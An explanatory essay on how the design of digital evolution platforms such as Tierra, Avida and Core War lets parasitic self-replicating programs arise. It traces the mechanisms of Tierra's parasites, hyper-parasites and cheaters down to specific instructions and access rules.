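# How the design of digital evolution platforms enables or suppresses parasites

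## Self-replicating programs and what counts as a parasite

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself, with occasional errors, inside a computer that exists only as software. When many such programs run together with limited memory and processor time, they will evolve, because copying errors produce variants and some variants leave more copies than others. Biologists and computer scientists have used such populations since the early 1990s to study evolution in conditions they can control completely and replay exactly. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* (2021), a review of the field, distinguishes these systems from most genetic algorithms, the better-known way of evolving things in a computer. In a genetic algorithm, the researcher scores each candidate with a formula and the software copies the highest scorers, whereas digital organisms copy themselves and their fitness is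 the number of copies they make.

Programs that copy themselves can evolve to do so using a neighbour's code or in ways that harm a neighbour. In Tierra, the first platform on which self-copying programs evolved successfully, parasites appeared without anyone planning them. In Avida, its best-known successor, they appeared only after researchers added an instruction that made them possible. Both platforms are documented in enough detail to trace this difference to particular design choices.

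### How a program copies itself

The software computer is a virtual machine, a program that imitates a processor, a memory and an operating system. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the paper that introduced Tierra, Ray (1991) explained why he did not evolve programs directly on real hardware. Evolving machine code might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate, and it would become obsolete along with the machine it ran on. Real machine languages are also brittle, so almost any random change to a working program breaks it. A virtual machine can use a language in which more programs still work after such changes.

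Each organism has a virtual processor with a few registers (slots that each hold one number), a stack for setting numbers aside, and an instruction pointer, which marks the next instruction to execute. The processor executes that instruction, moves the pointer forward one place and repeats. A jump instruction moves the pointer somewhere else. The processor doesn't check whose code the pointer has landed on unless the machine's designer builds in that check.

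Ray wrote Tierra's first organism by hand, an 80-instruction program he called the ancestor. To replicate, it searches for the marker patterns at its own beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then requests a block of memory of that length from the operating system and copies its instructions into the block one at a time in a loop. Finally, a divide instruction turns the block into a separate organism with its own instruction pointer. The first replication takes 839 executed instructions. Later ones skip the self-measurement and take 813, or about ten for every instruction copied. Avida's organisms also replicate by allocating memory, copying themselves and splitting, and *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) points out that they need the instructions for these steps in the right order.

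Ray thought of processor time as the counterpart of energy and memory as the counterpart of space. Tierra's operating system gives each organism a slice of processor time in turn. If all slices are the same size, an organism with half as much code to copy can reproduce roughly twice as fast, so selection favors shorter organisms. Ray could change this by giving longer organisms larger slices.

Variation comes from errors that the system deliberately introduces. Ray usually had it flip one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At 80 instructions a copy, roughly one offspring in 12 to 31 had a copying error. The system also flipped bits anywhere in memory, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed, and occasionally made instructions execute incorrectly, so that an increment might add two, or nothing.

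When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine that Ray called the reaper starts making room by removing the organism at the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom, and an organism that keeps making execution errors moves up faster than its neighbours. The reaper frees the dead organism's memory but doesn't erase the code in it.

### One soup, or many memories

Thomas Ray, an ecologist then at the University of Delaware, built Tierra around a single block of memory, which he called the soup. In most of the 1991 work it held 60,000 instructions, enough for about 375 ancestors and their unfinished offspring. An organism is a stretch of this soup, with other organisms' code on either side.

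Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. They modelled it on Tierra but divided the memory among the organisms. Ofria and Wilke's *Avida* describes each organism as a self-contained automaton with its own processor and a memory that holds only its genome at birth. That memory is circular, so a pointer that runs off the end returns to the organism's own first instruction. Each organism occupies one cell, and a newborn that lands in an occupied cell kills the occupant. In this basic arrangement, organisms affect one another mainly by competing for space. Adami and Brown, in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, wrote that they limited interactions to neighbours because they wanted to spread a population over many real processors, which Tierra's long-range interactions made impractical. Some years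 later, Adami wrote in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* that the system had virtually no co-evolution. This suited his purposes because it kept the population cleanly separate from the environment to which it was adapting.

### Whose code, and whose processor time

Biologists usually define parasitism by harm. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* also does this, defining a relationship as parasitic if one partner gains and the other loses, and commensal if one gains and the other is unaffected. Harm is a problematic criterion for programs because, when memory is full, every birth requires another program's death, so all programs harm one another by reproducing.

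A parasite is better defined by what it uses, as a program that replicates by using another program's code or processor time and gives nothing in return. Ray calls one form of this informational parasitism, in which a program runs another program's code but uses its own processor time. In energy parasitism, a program takes processor time that the operating system gave to another program. A free-rider benefits from a shared good without contributing to it, and may have no particular victim. A plain competitor runs its own code on its own processor time and is better at replicating.

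Tierra's first parasites, only 45 instructions long, had lost their copying routine. Each one jumped into a neighbour's routine, ran it on its own processor, and then returned to its own code. The neighbour's code stayed intact and its processor kept running at the same speed. Ray wrote that these parasites did their hosts no direct harm except as competitors, and called them "obligate commensal parasites". The 2021 review compares them to brood parasites, because the damage they do comes from taking up space that the host's offspring could have had, and it reserves "true parasitism" for Avida. Nobody disagrees about the mechanism, but the definition affects which programs are counted. Under a criterion of use, Tierra's first exploiters are informational parasites. A strict harm criterion would exclude them, and with them the best-documented case of a design allowing something its author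 had not built in.

Taking a neighbour's processor cycles, called energy parasitism, is a clearer case that counts under either definition, because the victim loses time it would have spent on its own offspring. Tierra later produced what Ray called hyper-parasites, whose copying routine does not hand control back. When an informational parasite jumps into that routine, its processor picks up the hyper-parasite's location and size, and it then copies the hyper-parasite's genome instead of its own. Avida's parasites, which depend on a purpose-built inject instruction, sit inside a host and take a share of its cycles that the researcher sets.

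Hyper-parasites also reveal a weakness in the obvious laboratory test for parasitism, which is to run a program alone and see whether it replicates. The test identifies the 45-instruction parasite, which cannot replicate alone, but misses a hyper-parasite, which can replicate alone and takes another program's processor only when one is within reach. Detecting a hyper-parasite requires tracing which processor is running which code and whose offspring are produced, which is possible at least in a virtual machine.

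A program that merely replicates faster than its competitors is not a parasite, even if it drives them extinct. In his competition trials, Ray put pairs of self-sufficient organisms of different lengths into a soup with mutation switched off. An organism of 79 instructions drove one of 93 extinct in about 6 million executed instructions. It took less than a million to eliminate an inefficient organism of 89, which needed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal to replicate. Yet when Ray cultured the 45-instruction parasite with the ancestor, their populations cycled together indefinitely. The parasite did less harm than the 79-instruction competitor because it cannot replicate without hosts, so its own numbers fall before it can eliminate them.

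To count as a parasite, a program that runs another's code must also give nothing in return. Ray split the ancestor by hand into two programs, one of 46 instructions and one of 64, each missing a part of the copying code that the other still had. Neither could replicate alone, but together both did, and the pair was stable. Each runs the other's code exactly as an informational parasite would, and they are mutualists only because each also supplies code the other needs.

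Free-riding is harder to distinguish from parasitism. The 2021 review describes a system by Colizzi and Hogeweg in which no replicator can copy itself and all of them depend on a neighbour to copy them. A string that is copied often but copies no others is free-riding on the rest of the population. One could equally call it a parasite on whichever neighbour is copying it, and the review uses "parasitic" and "cheater" for it interchangeably. "Free-rider" is the more useful word when the loss falls on a shared supply, and "parasite" when it falls on an identifiable program, but some cases will be in between.

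### Permitted, reachable, profitable

Before reporting any results, Ray wrote that the operating system and the instruction set together "will determine the topology of possible interactions between individuals", and he gave predator and prey, parasite and host, and mutualism as examples. The operating system allocates memory, shares out processor time and governs how programs communicate, and he expected algorithms to evolve that would exploit whatever it offered. Here, "substrate" means the virtual machine, its instruction set and its operating rules together.

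This is close to true by definition as a claim about what is possible, since a program can only do what its machine will execute. The 1991 paper could not test it by comparing designs because, as Ray noted, the results came from the first organism and the first instruction set he designed. For parasites to establish themselves in a population unaided, the design has to permit the exploitation, mutation has to be able to produce it, and it has to give the parasites a reproductive advantage. A platform can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

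A platform's specification is mostly enough to tell whether its design permits exploitation. This depends largely on access rights, meaning permission to read, execute or write memory that belongs to another program. Tierra lets every organism read and execute any code in the soup but write only in its own blocks. In basic Avida, an organism looking for a place to jump to searches only its own genome. If it loses its copying code, it cannot find another copy, and more generations would not change that.

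Whether mutation can produce a parasite depends on the platform's language as well as its access rights. Ray showed how a single flipped bit could turn the ancestor's offspring into the 45-instruction parasite. One such change is enough partly because Tierra uses template addressing, in which a jump carries a short pattern and goes to the nearest code with the matching pattern, within a search limit. A program that has lost its copying routine can therefore find another program's routine with the call it already has. With exact numeric addresses, a mutation would have to produce the right number. Ray estimated that some versions of Redcode, the language of the programming game Core War, have about 10^11 different instructions if the numbers built into them are counted, whereas Tierra's language has 32.

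The substrate allowed Ray's hand-made mutualists, and they persisted once he had built them, but they seem hard for evolution to reach. Ray did not know of any that had evolved, and the review thirty years later still reported none. The reason is unclear. One guess is that a mutualism of this sort needs two complementary losses in two lineages, while a parasite needs only one. Or perhaps nobody ran the right experiment for long enough.

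A parasite's success depends on the operating rules and on the other organisms in the soup. The 45-instruction parasite has a little over half as much code to copy as the ancestor, and Ray found that it has the advantage where the rules for sharing out processor time favour small organisms. That advantage shrinks as hosts become scarce, because more parasites then have no copying routine within the search limit, and their failed calls move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts can also change. In some of Ray's runs, organisms of 79 instructions dominated for long periods during which parasites kept arising by mutation but failed to spread, even though the design permitted parasitism.

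If parasites arose and spread by themselves on a platform, we can answer all three questions about it. If it has no parasites, we can't answer any of them until somebody reads the specification or inserts a working parasite by hand. Ray inserted one by hand, placing a single parasite in the soup between two of his 79-instruction organisms. It reproduced a little at first, then died out.

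## Readable and executable memory in Tierra

Programs that share one memory can overwrite one another, and Ray had to prevent this before anything could evolve in the soup. He cited Core War as a warning, because its programs destroy each other on contact. His solution, which he called a "semi-permeable membrane", stops organisms from changing one another's code but lets them read and execute it.

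### What the memory rule protects

An organism in Tierra has exclusive write access to at most two blocks of memory, the one where it was born and the one it requests for its offspring. When it executes the divide instruction, it loses write access to the second block and can request another. It can read and execute memory outside its own blocks without restriction.

Tierra's organisms could have shared one memory without being able to read and execute each other's code. The manual for a later version, by Ray, Hart and colleagues, describes access rights as adjustable settings. The system distinguishes three classes of memory: an organism's own, other organisms' and unowned. Each class has a setting from 0 to 7, which is the sum of its restrictions: 1 blocks execution, 2 blocks writing and 4 blocks reading. By default, the setting is 2 for other organisms' memory and 0 for the rest, so an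 organism can write in unowned memory as well as its own.

The distributed version came with only the write check switched on. Ray and colleagues explained that every check uses processor time on the real computer and that write protection was "the only one likely to be used". To add the other checks, a user had to activate a line in a configuration file and recompile. This would have prevented organisms from reading or executing the code of living neighbours, without changing the soup or the ancestor.

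Organisms can execute code in unowned memory, so a dead organism's copying routine remains usable until something overwrites it. Tierra can record whose instructions each genotype (each exact sequence of instructions) executes. In the sample record reproduced in the manual, all five genotypes with execution marks had run code in unowned memory as well as code belonging to other organisms.

Ray suspected that parasites cannot distinguish between live code, dead code and the half-copied code of an unfinished offspring. He thought this might be why they copy so sloppily, moving code between organisms and rearranging genomes on a large scale, although he had not worked out the mechanism. Sloppy copying changed genomes even with mutation switched off, so when he wanted to study parasites and hosts without evolution, he also had to require that organisms breed true.

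### Jumping to a pattern

In Tierra, a program that has permission to run a neighbour's routine still needs a way to find it. It does this through template addressing, an idea Ray took from molecular biology. A protein molecule can interact with another molecule without holding its coordinates, because the two drift together and part of one surface is complementary to part of the other.

Tierra has two instructions that do nothing when executed, NOP-0 and NOP-1, and short strings of them serve as patterns. Suppose a program contains the jump instruction JMP followed by NOP-0, NOP-0, NOP-0, NOP-1. The system searches outward from the JMP in both directions for the nearest complementary string, NOP-1, NOP-1, NOP-1, NOP-0. If it finds one, it moves the instruction pointer to the end of that string, where execution continues. If it finds none within the search limit, it records an error and ignores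 the jump. CALL also jumps to a pattern, but it leaves a return address on the stack so that a later RET can move the pointer back. Two other instructions search backward or forward for a pattern and get its address without moving the pointer.

The search does not check which organism owns the code it finds. A normal organism uses its own routines only because they are nearest. Ray's *Assembler source code for the ancestral creature* (1995) numbers the ancestor's instructions from 0 to 79. The call to the copying routine is instruction 28, and its target marker begins at instruction 40. The same marker in an adjacent ancestor is more than 60 instructions away, so the call never reaches the neighbour's routine while the ancestor's own is intact.

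The ancestor's markers are twelve groups of four NOPs, which take up 48 of its 80 instructions. In the program listing, all twelve groups are different, and only sixteen patterns are possible. Four out of five mutations in a marker destroy it by turning a NOP into some other kind of instruction. The rest swap a 0 for a 1 or the reverse, and three out of four of these swaps produce a pattern that already has another function in the program. This crowding partly explains why one small error could produce a working parasite.

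### One flipped bit in instruction 42

The ancestor marks its beginning with 1111, its end with 1110 and the start of its copying routine with 1100. The copying routine's marker occupies instructions 40 to 43. Ray's example starts with an error in the lowest bit of instruction 42, which changes a NOP-0 into a NOP-1. The marker is now 1110, the same as the end marker.

An organism born with this error still has all 80 instructions. Like any newborn, it first measures itself by searching forward for its end marker. It finds the false marker at instruction 40 before the true one at instruction 75, so it calculates its length as 45 and requests a 45-instruction block of memory for its offspring.

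The mutant then calls the copying routine. Ray describes only the result, that the organism copies instructions 0 to 44, but the listing implies a step in between. The call searches for the pattern 1100, which no longer appears anywhere in the mutant's body, so it cannot find the mutant's own copying routine, although that routine is intact. The mutant can reproduce only if the search continues into a neighbour and finds a copying routine there. The first program to borrow a neighbour's routine was therefore probably the 80-instruction mutant, one generation before the 45-instruction parasite.

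The offspring has lost the copying routine but has a valid end marker, because the mutated pattern now sits at the end of its code, followed by one more instruction, as in the ancestor. It measures itself as 45 instructions long, which is now correct, and its own offspring will have the same length. The parasite can found a lineage because the flipped bit that cut off the copying routine also left a usable marker at the cut.

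When the parasite calls for 1100, the search again runs past the parasite's own boundaries. An ancestor next to it has a matching marker about 60 instructions from the call, well within Ray's usual search limit of 200 to 400. The parasite's pointer jumps there and runs the neighbour's routine.

The manual reproduces a debugger display of a parasite doing this. The parasite begins at address 12595, but its instruction pointer is at 12572, 23 places before its first instruction and so inside another program. The neighbour's code is copying the parasite, using the parasite's own registers and stack. One register holds the address being copied from, 37 places into the parasite's body. A second holds the address being copied to, 37 places into the block for its offspring, and a third holds the number of instructions still to copy, which is seven. The stack holds a return address 33 places into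 the parasite, where the ancestor's listing has the divide instruction.

Ray reported that parasites typically begin to emerge within the first few million instructions of a run. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In a sample run in the manual, copying errors affected about one birth in eight. The ancestor has 400 bits, five per instruction, so an error will hit the right bit in about one birth in 3,200. The run had 3,644 births in its first four million instructions, and by the next log entry the 45-instruction parasite already had a population of 14. The close match in this single run is partly luck, and the calculation leaves out mutations that strike organisms after birth, but it shows that the parasite did not need a long sequence of improbable steps.

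### What the parasite saves

The ancestor's copying routine is a loop that goes round once for each instruction copied. Each pass copies one instruction, reduces the count of instructions remaining, checks whether the count has reached zero, runs through four NOPs that happen to be in the way, advances the two addresses and jumps back. That makes ten steps. The last pass needs only four, because it leaves the loop early. Everything outside the loop, including requesting memory, calling the routine and dividing, takes 19 steps. A program of *n* instructions that replicates in this way therefore needs

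10(*n* − 1) + 4 + 19 = 10*n* + 13 steps.

For the ancestor's 80 instructions this gives 813, the figure Ray recorded for its second and later replications. For the parasite's 45 instructions it gives an estimated 463, assuming that the parasite always finds a copying routine at the first attempt and that the routine is the same as the ancestor's. On these assumptions the parasite replicates about 1.76 times as fast as the ancestor. For the first offspring the ratio is about 1.72, because both programs take 26 extra steps, mostly to measure themselves.

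Ray (1996) wrote in *parasites* that such organisms could replicate "almost twice as fast as their hosts" because they had only half as much to copy. This slightly overstates the speed of the first parasite, which is 56 per cent as long as the ancestor and would be only 1.78 times as fast even ignoring the steps outside the copy loop. The estimate also counts executed instructions rather than time. If the operating system gave out processor time in proportion to length, the parasite would be about 1 per cent slower than the ancestor.

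An independent organism can gain the same kind of advantage by becoming shorter. *Evolving Parallel Computation* describes a typical run that begins with two size groups, one near the ancestor's length and one of much smaller parasites. In that run, fully independent programs eventually shrink to as few as 22 instructions, less than half the length of the first parasite. Ray had written the ancestor as a test program for debugging the simulator, and its length was part of why parasitism was so advantageous at the start.

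Even so, shorter hosts do not necessarily reduce the parasites' advantage. In the only run analysed in detail when Ray and colleagues wrote the manual, hosts of 69 instructions and parasites of 31 dominated the soup together for a time. The hosts were more than twice as long as the parasites, a wider gap than at the beginning.

### What the exploit depends on

The most obvious requirement is open execution. If Tierra had blocked organisms from running one another's code, the mutant with the flipped bit could not have used another organism's copying routine. The mutation would only have caused sterility, and the 45-instruction parasite would never have appeared. But Tierra has a separate setting for unowned memory, so blocking execution of only living organisms' code would leave dead organisms' routines available. A parasite could then reproduce whenever it was near usable remains. It is hard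 to guess whether this would happen often enough to sustain a population, since new births keep overwriting dead code.

Blocking reads would have a less certain effect. The parasite reads only its own instructions when it copies itself, and it executes the host's code without reading it as data. Only the search for a marker, which the system performs for the parasite, examines the host's memory. Read protection would stop this parasite only if it also applied to that search.

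The search must also be able to cross an organism's boundary. Confining it to the organism's own block would make the mutant's call fail, just as blocking execution would. But the instruction pointer could still cross the boundary, because it moves on by one after each ordinary instruction and can run off the end of one program into the next. Ray found later organisms that depended on this and could replicate only when a close relative lay next to them in memory. Confining the search would therefore stop the first parasite but still let organisms execute code in an adjacent program.

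Once a parasite reaches the copying routine, it can use the routine to copy itself because nothing in the code specifies which program to copy. Ray's *Abbreviated code for implementing the CPU cycle of the Tierra Simulator* (1995) defines the central instruction, which copies whatever is at the address in one register to the address in another. The registers belong to the processor running the code, so a parasite's processor copies the parasite. If the routine began by measuring the program that contains it, the parasite's call would produce copies of the host. Hyper-parasites later evolved a version of this defence. The routine was shareable as a side effect of Ray's decision to keep the instruction set very small, which ruled out writing numbers into instructions and left registers and the stack as the only operands.

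Control also returns to the parasite when the copying is finished. The RET instruction takes its destination from the caller's stack, so the parasite's processor goes back to the parasite's code and executes the divide instruction there. This return seems useful but not strictly necessary. If the routine ended by jumping into the host's main loop instead, the parasite's processor would stay in the host's code, but its registers would still hold the parasite's location and length, and according to the listing it would go on producing parasites. If the routine led somewhere without a divide instruction, the parasite could not reproduce.

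Finally, the parasite and its host need to use the same markers. The parasite's call works on any neighbour that still labels its copying routine 1100. At the start of a run every organism does, because they all descend from one ancestor. If a researcher seeded the soup with founders that used different markers, a parasite derived from one might find no usable routine in the others. A host lineage that evolves a different marker must also change its own call, or it will lose access to its own copying routine and have to use a neighbour's, as the first mutant did.

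### Whether the parasites were built in

Ray concluded that these interactions "are not programmed into the system, but emerge spontaneously". He also took them as a sign that Tierra was behaving like nature. In 1992, the University of Delaware publication *Messenger* quoted him on the organisms' mutual exploitation: "this is just the way it works in the biological world".

Tim Taylor and John Hallam, at the University of Edinburgh, were more cautious about what Tierra could show. In *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs* (1997), they distinguished three possible sources for any feature of an evolved population. It may be a historical accident, it may come from the particular components and rules of the system, or it may be general to a wide class of evolving systems. They thought the emergence of parasites in Tierra owed much to the design of its language, although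 parasites also appear in nature and so might seem general. A jump in Tierra can land in a nearby program as easily as in the program that made it, and once this is taken into account, they wrote, the emergence of parasites "becomes a little less surprising". They added that parasites had also evolved in Computer Zoo, a similar system by Jakob Skipper, who had likewise concluded that remote execution (running code that belongs to another program) seemed essential.

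Ray is right about how the parasites originated. Tierra has no instruction for parasitism, its ancestor does not parasitise anything, and the 45-instruction program appeared through random mutation. Taylor and Hallam do not dispute this, but they object to generalising from it, and the details of instruction 42 make their case stronger than they made it. The ancestor was a single bit away from a lineage of parasites, and Tierra already let programs run other programs' code and provided a search that would find it, so it would have been more surprising if parasites had not appeared.

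Their argument is less convincing for what happened next. Ray tested fifteen different parasites of 51 instructions against one of the 79-instruction hosts that resist the original parasite. Fourteen failed to invade, but the fifteenth established itself and entered a stable cycle with the host. This successful parasite was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven others of unknown origin, and Ray could not explain how it overcame the host's resistance. Tierra's rules permitted this too, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted it from them.

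Tierra and Computer Zoo provide little evidence on whether parasites arise in evolving systems generally, because both allow remote execution and so cannot show what happens without it. Taylor and Hallam built a system called Cosmos in which organisms cannot directly execute one another's code, reasoning that biological cells cannot do so either. Its first runs gave somewhat different results from Tierra's, but Cosmos also changed how programs obtain energy and how they die, so the differences cannot be attributed to the execution rule alone.

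Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) come closer to Ray's view. They write that the emergence of parasites in evolving replicating systems "appears to be inevitable", citing models and laboratory experiments on the RNA world, a hypothesised early stage of life in which RNA molecules replicated before cells existed. This is good evidence that parasites are not peculiar to Tierra's language, but weaker evidence that they will arise under any access rules, because molecules not enclosed in cells are exposed to one another, as Tierra's programs are. Taylor and Hallam themselves accepted that such molecules could do something analogous to running a neighbour's code.

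A more direct test would use Tierra's protection settings. A researcher could compare runs in which organisms may execute any code with runs in which they may execute only their own, keeping the ancestor, soup and mutation rates the same. In the restricted runs, the researcher would have to block execution of unowned memory as well as other organisms' memory, or parasites might survive by using routines left behind by dead organisms.

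## Whose processor runs the shared code

A parasite in Tierra runs its neighbour's copying routine on its own processor, so the neighbour loses nothing directly. However, the parasite cannot check the instructions it runs, and its processor will return to its own code only if those instructions send it back. Ray (1996) writes in *hyper-parasites* that running another organism's code "creates a vulnerability". Open execution therefore exposes the caller as well as the owner of the code, and in Tierra the caller has more to lose.

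### What goes along with a call

Ray (1998) explains in *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* that a call leaves its return address on the caller's own stack. If the called code never executes RET, the address stays there, and the operating system doesn't intervene.

No instruction lets one organism change another's registers, but a processor running another organism's code changes its own registers as that code specifies. The ancestor's copying routine saves three registers at the start and restores them before it returns, so a parasite that calls it gets them back intact. Ray wrote the routine this way, but the system does not require it.

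Tierra also decides whether to allow a write by checking which organism is executing the instruction, regardless of whose code contains it. A parasite can therefore use another organism's code to request memory for itself, write in its own memory blocks and split off its own offspring.

### The hyper-parasite 0080gai

Ray (1995), in *hyper-parasites*, describes an 80-instruction program, 0080gai, that differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. Two of its changes let it take over a parasite's processor. Its copying routine does not return to the caller, and it measures itself again each time it reproduces.

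In the flow chart in Ray's 1991 paper, 0080gai's copying loop ends by jumping backward to the pattern 0011, which sits directly after the hyper-parasite's own CALL instruction. Execution then continues with the next instruction, divide. A RET would have taken the hyper-parasite's own processor to the same place, so replacing it with a jump makes no difference there. But a RET would have returned a parasite's processor to the parasite, whereas the jump sends it into the hyper-parasite's main loop.

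When the 45-instruction parasite calls this routine, the parasite's registers hold its own location and length, so the routine first copies the parasite. The processor then reaches the hyper-parasite's divide instruction, which releases the copy as a new parasite. Next, the processor jumps to the hyper-parasite's self-measurement code. There it finds the hyper-parasite's markers, loads the hyper-parasite's address and length into its registers, requests a block of 80 instructions and copies the hyper-parasite into it. It then divides, measures again and repeats. Ray wrote only that the parasite replicates the hyper-parasite "thereafter"; the order of steps in the chart implies that one parasite is born first.

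None of this violates write protection. The parasite's code is intact, but its processor no longer runs it, and the operating system keeps giving that processor time. The processor could even keep making hyper-parasites after the original hyper-parasite died, for as long as the dead hyper-parasite's code survived.

The chart also suggests why the two changes occur together. 0080gai's copying routine doesn't save or restore registers. At the end of a copy, the counter that held the program's length has reached zero, so the hyper-parasite has to measure itself again before it can make another offspring. The measuring code resets the hyper-parasite's own registers, and it also overwrites the registers of any other processor that runs it.

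The ancestor was close to this design, as it was to the first parasite. Its main loop ends with a jump that searches for the complement of 0010. Flipping one bit would change this pattern to 0000 and send execution back to the start marker, so the program would measure itself before every offspring. Based on the ancestor's figures, this would add about 26 steps, or 3 per cent, to each replication. Flipping one bit in the copying loop's exit pattern, from 0100 to 1100, would then remove the return. If values left on the stack do no harm, the first flip alone would leave a viable program, and both together would produce a working hyper-parasite. These steps are inferred from the code listing, and 0080gai may well have evolved by another route.

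If all time slices are equal, a hyper-parasite with one captured processor produces offspring about twice as fast as it would alone. Ray described such hosts as "parallelizing themselves". Capture harms the parasites in two ways, because the processor stops making parasites and starts making their competitors. In the run that Ray analysed in most detail, a 70-instruction hyper-parasite and its relatives drove the parasites to extinction.

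Tierra's monitoring software can distinguish borrowing from capture. It sets one mark when an organism runs another's code to copy its own instructions, and a different mark when it does so to copy another organism's. In the manual's sample record, all five genotypes with such marks have both. This does not show that hyper-parasites captured them, because a single occurrence sets a mark and parasites copy sloppily even without hyper-parasites.

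### Pointers passed between neighbours

After the hyper-parasites had eliminated the parasites, most neighbours in the soup were close relatives. Ray (1995), in *social hyper-parasites*, describes 61-instruction programs that replicate only in groups. When one of them, 0061acg, jumps back to measure itself, it searches for a pattern found at its end instead of its beginning. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands in that neighbour's tail. The pointer then runs off the neighbour's end into the beginning of 0061acg, where the self-measurement code starts.

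Ray thought this arrangement evolved because it allowed programs to be shorter. The social programs are 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their markers use three NOPs instead of four. Three NOPs allow only eight patterns, and catching one another's jumps helps the programs work with so few.

It also means that every replication sends the processor through memory that its owner does not control. Ray (1995), in *cheaters*, describes a 27-instruction program, 0027aab, that sits between two social programs and intercepts the pointer. According to the flow chart in the 1991 paper, the cheater loads its own address and length into the registers, then sends the pointer to the social program below, past the self-measurement code. The social program's processor then requests memory, copies and divides as usual, but it copies the cheater. Unlike 0080gai, the cheater gives the processor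 back almost immediately, because it only needs to change the registers.

Another social program, 0061aab, avoided this danger. Ray reports that it searches for an end marker that appears only where the tail of one such program touches the head of the next. It depends on its neighbour too, but only to read this pattern, and its processor stays in its own code. A different program between the two would spoil the measurement without gaining a processor. Yet the pointer-passing design prevailed, which Ray attributed to its tolerance of gaps between neighbours. That tolerance presumably also allowed cheaters to arise.

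Carleton University's *EvoSec 2025W Lecture 8* (2025), a set of course notes, describes the social programs as having "proto-trust" but no way to enforce it. The notes add that trust implies a choice about whether to interact. By that standard, even "proto-trust" is an overstatement, because Tierra has no instruction that lets a program check whose code it is about to execute or refuse to execute it. The notes are right about enforcement, though, and the same point applies to a parasite calling a hyper-parasite.

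### Other rules for calling code

Tierra could have let programs use one another's code without sending the caller's processor into it. The claims below are inferences from Tierra's code, except where a platform is named as having the rule.

Alternatively, the owner's processor could do the copying. The caller would submit a request to be copied, and its instruction pointer would never leave its own code, so no other program could capture it. But copying a 45-instruction parasite would take the owner 444 steps in the ancestor's loop, more than half of the 813 the ancestor needs to produce its own offspring. The parasite would then be taking processor time instead of only borrowing code, and selection would favour owners that ignored requests. The owner would also need permission to write in the caller's reserved block, which Tierra's write protection forbids. Colizzi and Hogeweg's system,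 in which replicators copy their neighbours, has roughly this rule, and free-riders exploit it.

Later versions of Tierra have part of what this rule would need. Ray's manual describes instructions called put and get, which let one organism place a number in another's input buffer. The receiver's processor acts on the number only if the receiver's own code reads it.

The system could also save the caller's registers and restore them when the call ends. This would have no effect on 0080gai if the call ended only when the called code executed RET, so the system would have to force a return, for example after a fixed number of steps. The limit could not be very short, because copying takes about ten steps per instruction. Within that limit, the called code could still fill the caller's reserved block with something else, and restoring the registers would not undo that. Saving the registers would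 also not protect the social programs, because their processors enter a neighbour by a jump and leave by running off its end, without making a call.

Forced returns, though meant to make calling safe for everyone, would also help parasites. The 45-instruction parasite needs only to find a copy in its reserved block and to get its own registers back, and this rule would guarantee the return of the registers. It would also stop hyper-parasites from capturing processors, which is one of the hosts' most effective defences.

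The system could instead copy the routine into the caller's memory and run it there. The jumps in 0080gai's routine go to the nearest matching pattern, so in a copy inside the parasite they would go to the parasite's markers. The exit jump would lead to the parasite's own divide instruction, and the parasite's processor would not end up copying the hyper-parasite. The parasite's next request would still be for a block of length zero, because the routine does not restore the parasite's registers.

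Requiring a parasite to run its own copy of a host's code could also remove the reason for parasitism. The ancestor's copying routine is 35 instructions long, so at the usual ten steps per instruction, a parasite would need about 350 steps to copy it. It saves the same number by leaving the routine out of its genome, so it would gain only if it could use one copy for several offspring or if the system made the copy without using the parasite's processor time. Tierra's open read access already lets organisms copy a neighbour's code, but running the code in place takes fewer steps.

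A narrower rule would let a processor execute foreign code but not request memory or divide while doing so. The first parasites could still reproduce, because they use a host's code only for copying and request memory and divide in their own. 0080gai could still trap a parasite's processor but could no longer use it to produce offspring. The rule would not stop the 27-instruction cheater, which changes the registers and then lets the social program request memory and divide in its own code.

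Tierra has a setting that would stop both, although Ray added it for a different purpose. It cancels a division if the offspring is not the same length as its parent. Under this setting, a captured 45-instruction parasite could not produce an 80-instruction hyper-parasite, and a 61-instruction social program could not produce a 27-instruction cheater. The setting would not stop a captor of the same length as its victim. A stricter setting, which requires the offspring to have exactly the same genotype as the parent, would stop that too, but Ray provided it to stop evolution altogether.

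## Writable memory in Core War and later program soups

Tierra's parasites and hyper-parasites exploit other programs without changing their instructions, because the operating system stops programs from writing to each other's memory. Core War and several later systems let programs overwrite each other. Researchers who worked with these systems describe a great deal of erasure and hardly any parasitism, even though programs in them can also read and run each other's code.

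### Erasing, capturing and using

D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney set out the rules of Core War in 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells with one instruction in each. The machine executes one instruction for each warrior in turn, and the last warrior still running wins. The machine does not distinguish between code and data, so a warrior can read, execute or overwrite any cell (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, *Digital Red Queen*, 2026).

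A warrior starts with one process, meaning one instruction pointer, and can create more with the SPL instruction. The DAT instruction ends any process that executes it. Some warriors scatter DATs through memory so that an opponent might execute one, a tactic players call bombing. Others scan for the opponent before attacking, or copy themselves to many places so that no single hit will destroy them.

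Bombing destroys a rival, but the attacker does not use the rival's code or processor. The rules also permit hijacking, in which the attacker writes a jump instead of a DAT, so that the opponent's process executes the attacker's code. If that code makes copies of the attacker, hijacking is also energy parasitism, much like the capture of processors by Tierra's hyper-parasites. A warrior could also run its opponent's copying routine without altering it, as Tierra's first parasite did, and this would not require write access.

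A program can destroy another with one successful write, but a parasite needs its victim's code or processor to keep working, at least until the parasite has reproduced. Ray added write protection to Tierra to stop programs from destroying each other as they do in Core War.

### Coreworld

Shortly before Ray built Tierra, Steen Rasmussen and three colleagues tried to evolve programs under rules close to Core War's. They called their simulator VENUS in *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989), but it is better known as Coreworld, from the title of their 1990 journal paper. They filled its 3,584 memory cells with random instructions. An instruction could alter any other within a set distance. They also added noise, so that instructions sometimes changed when copied and new instruction pointers appeared in random places.

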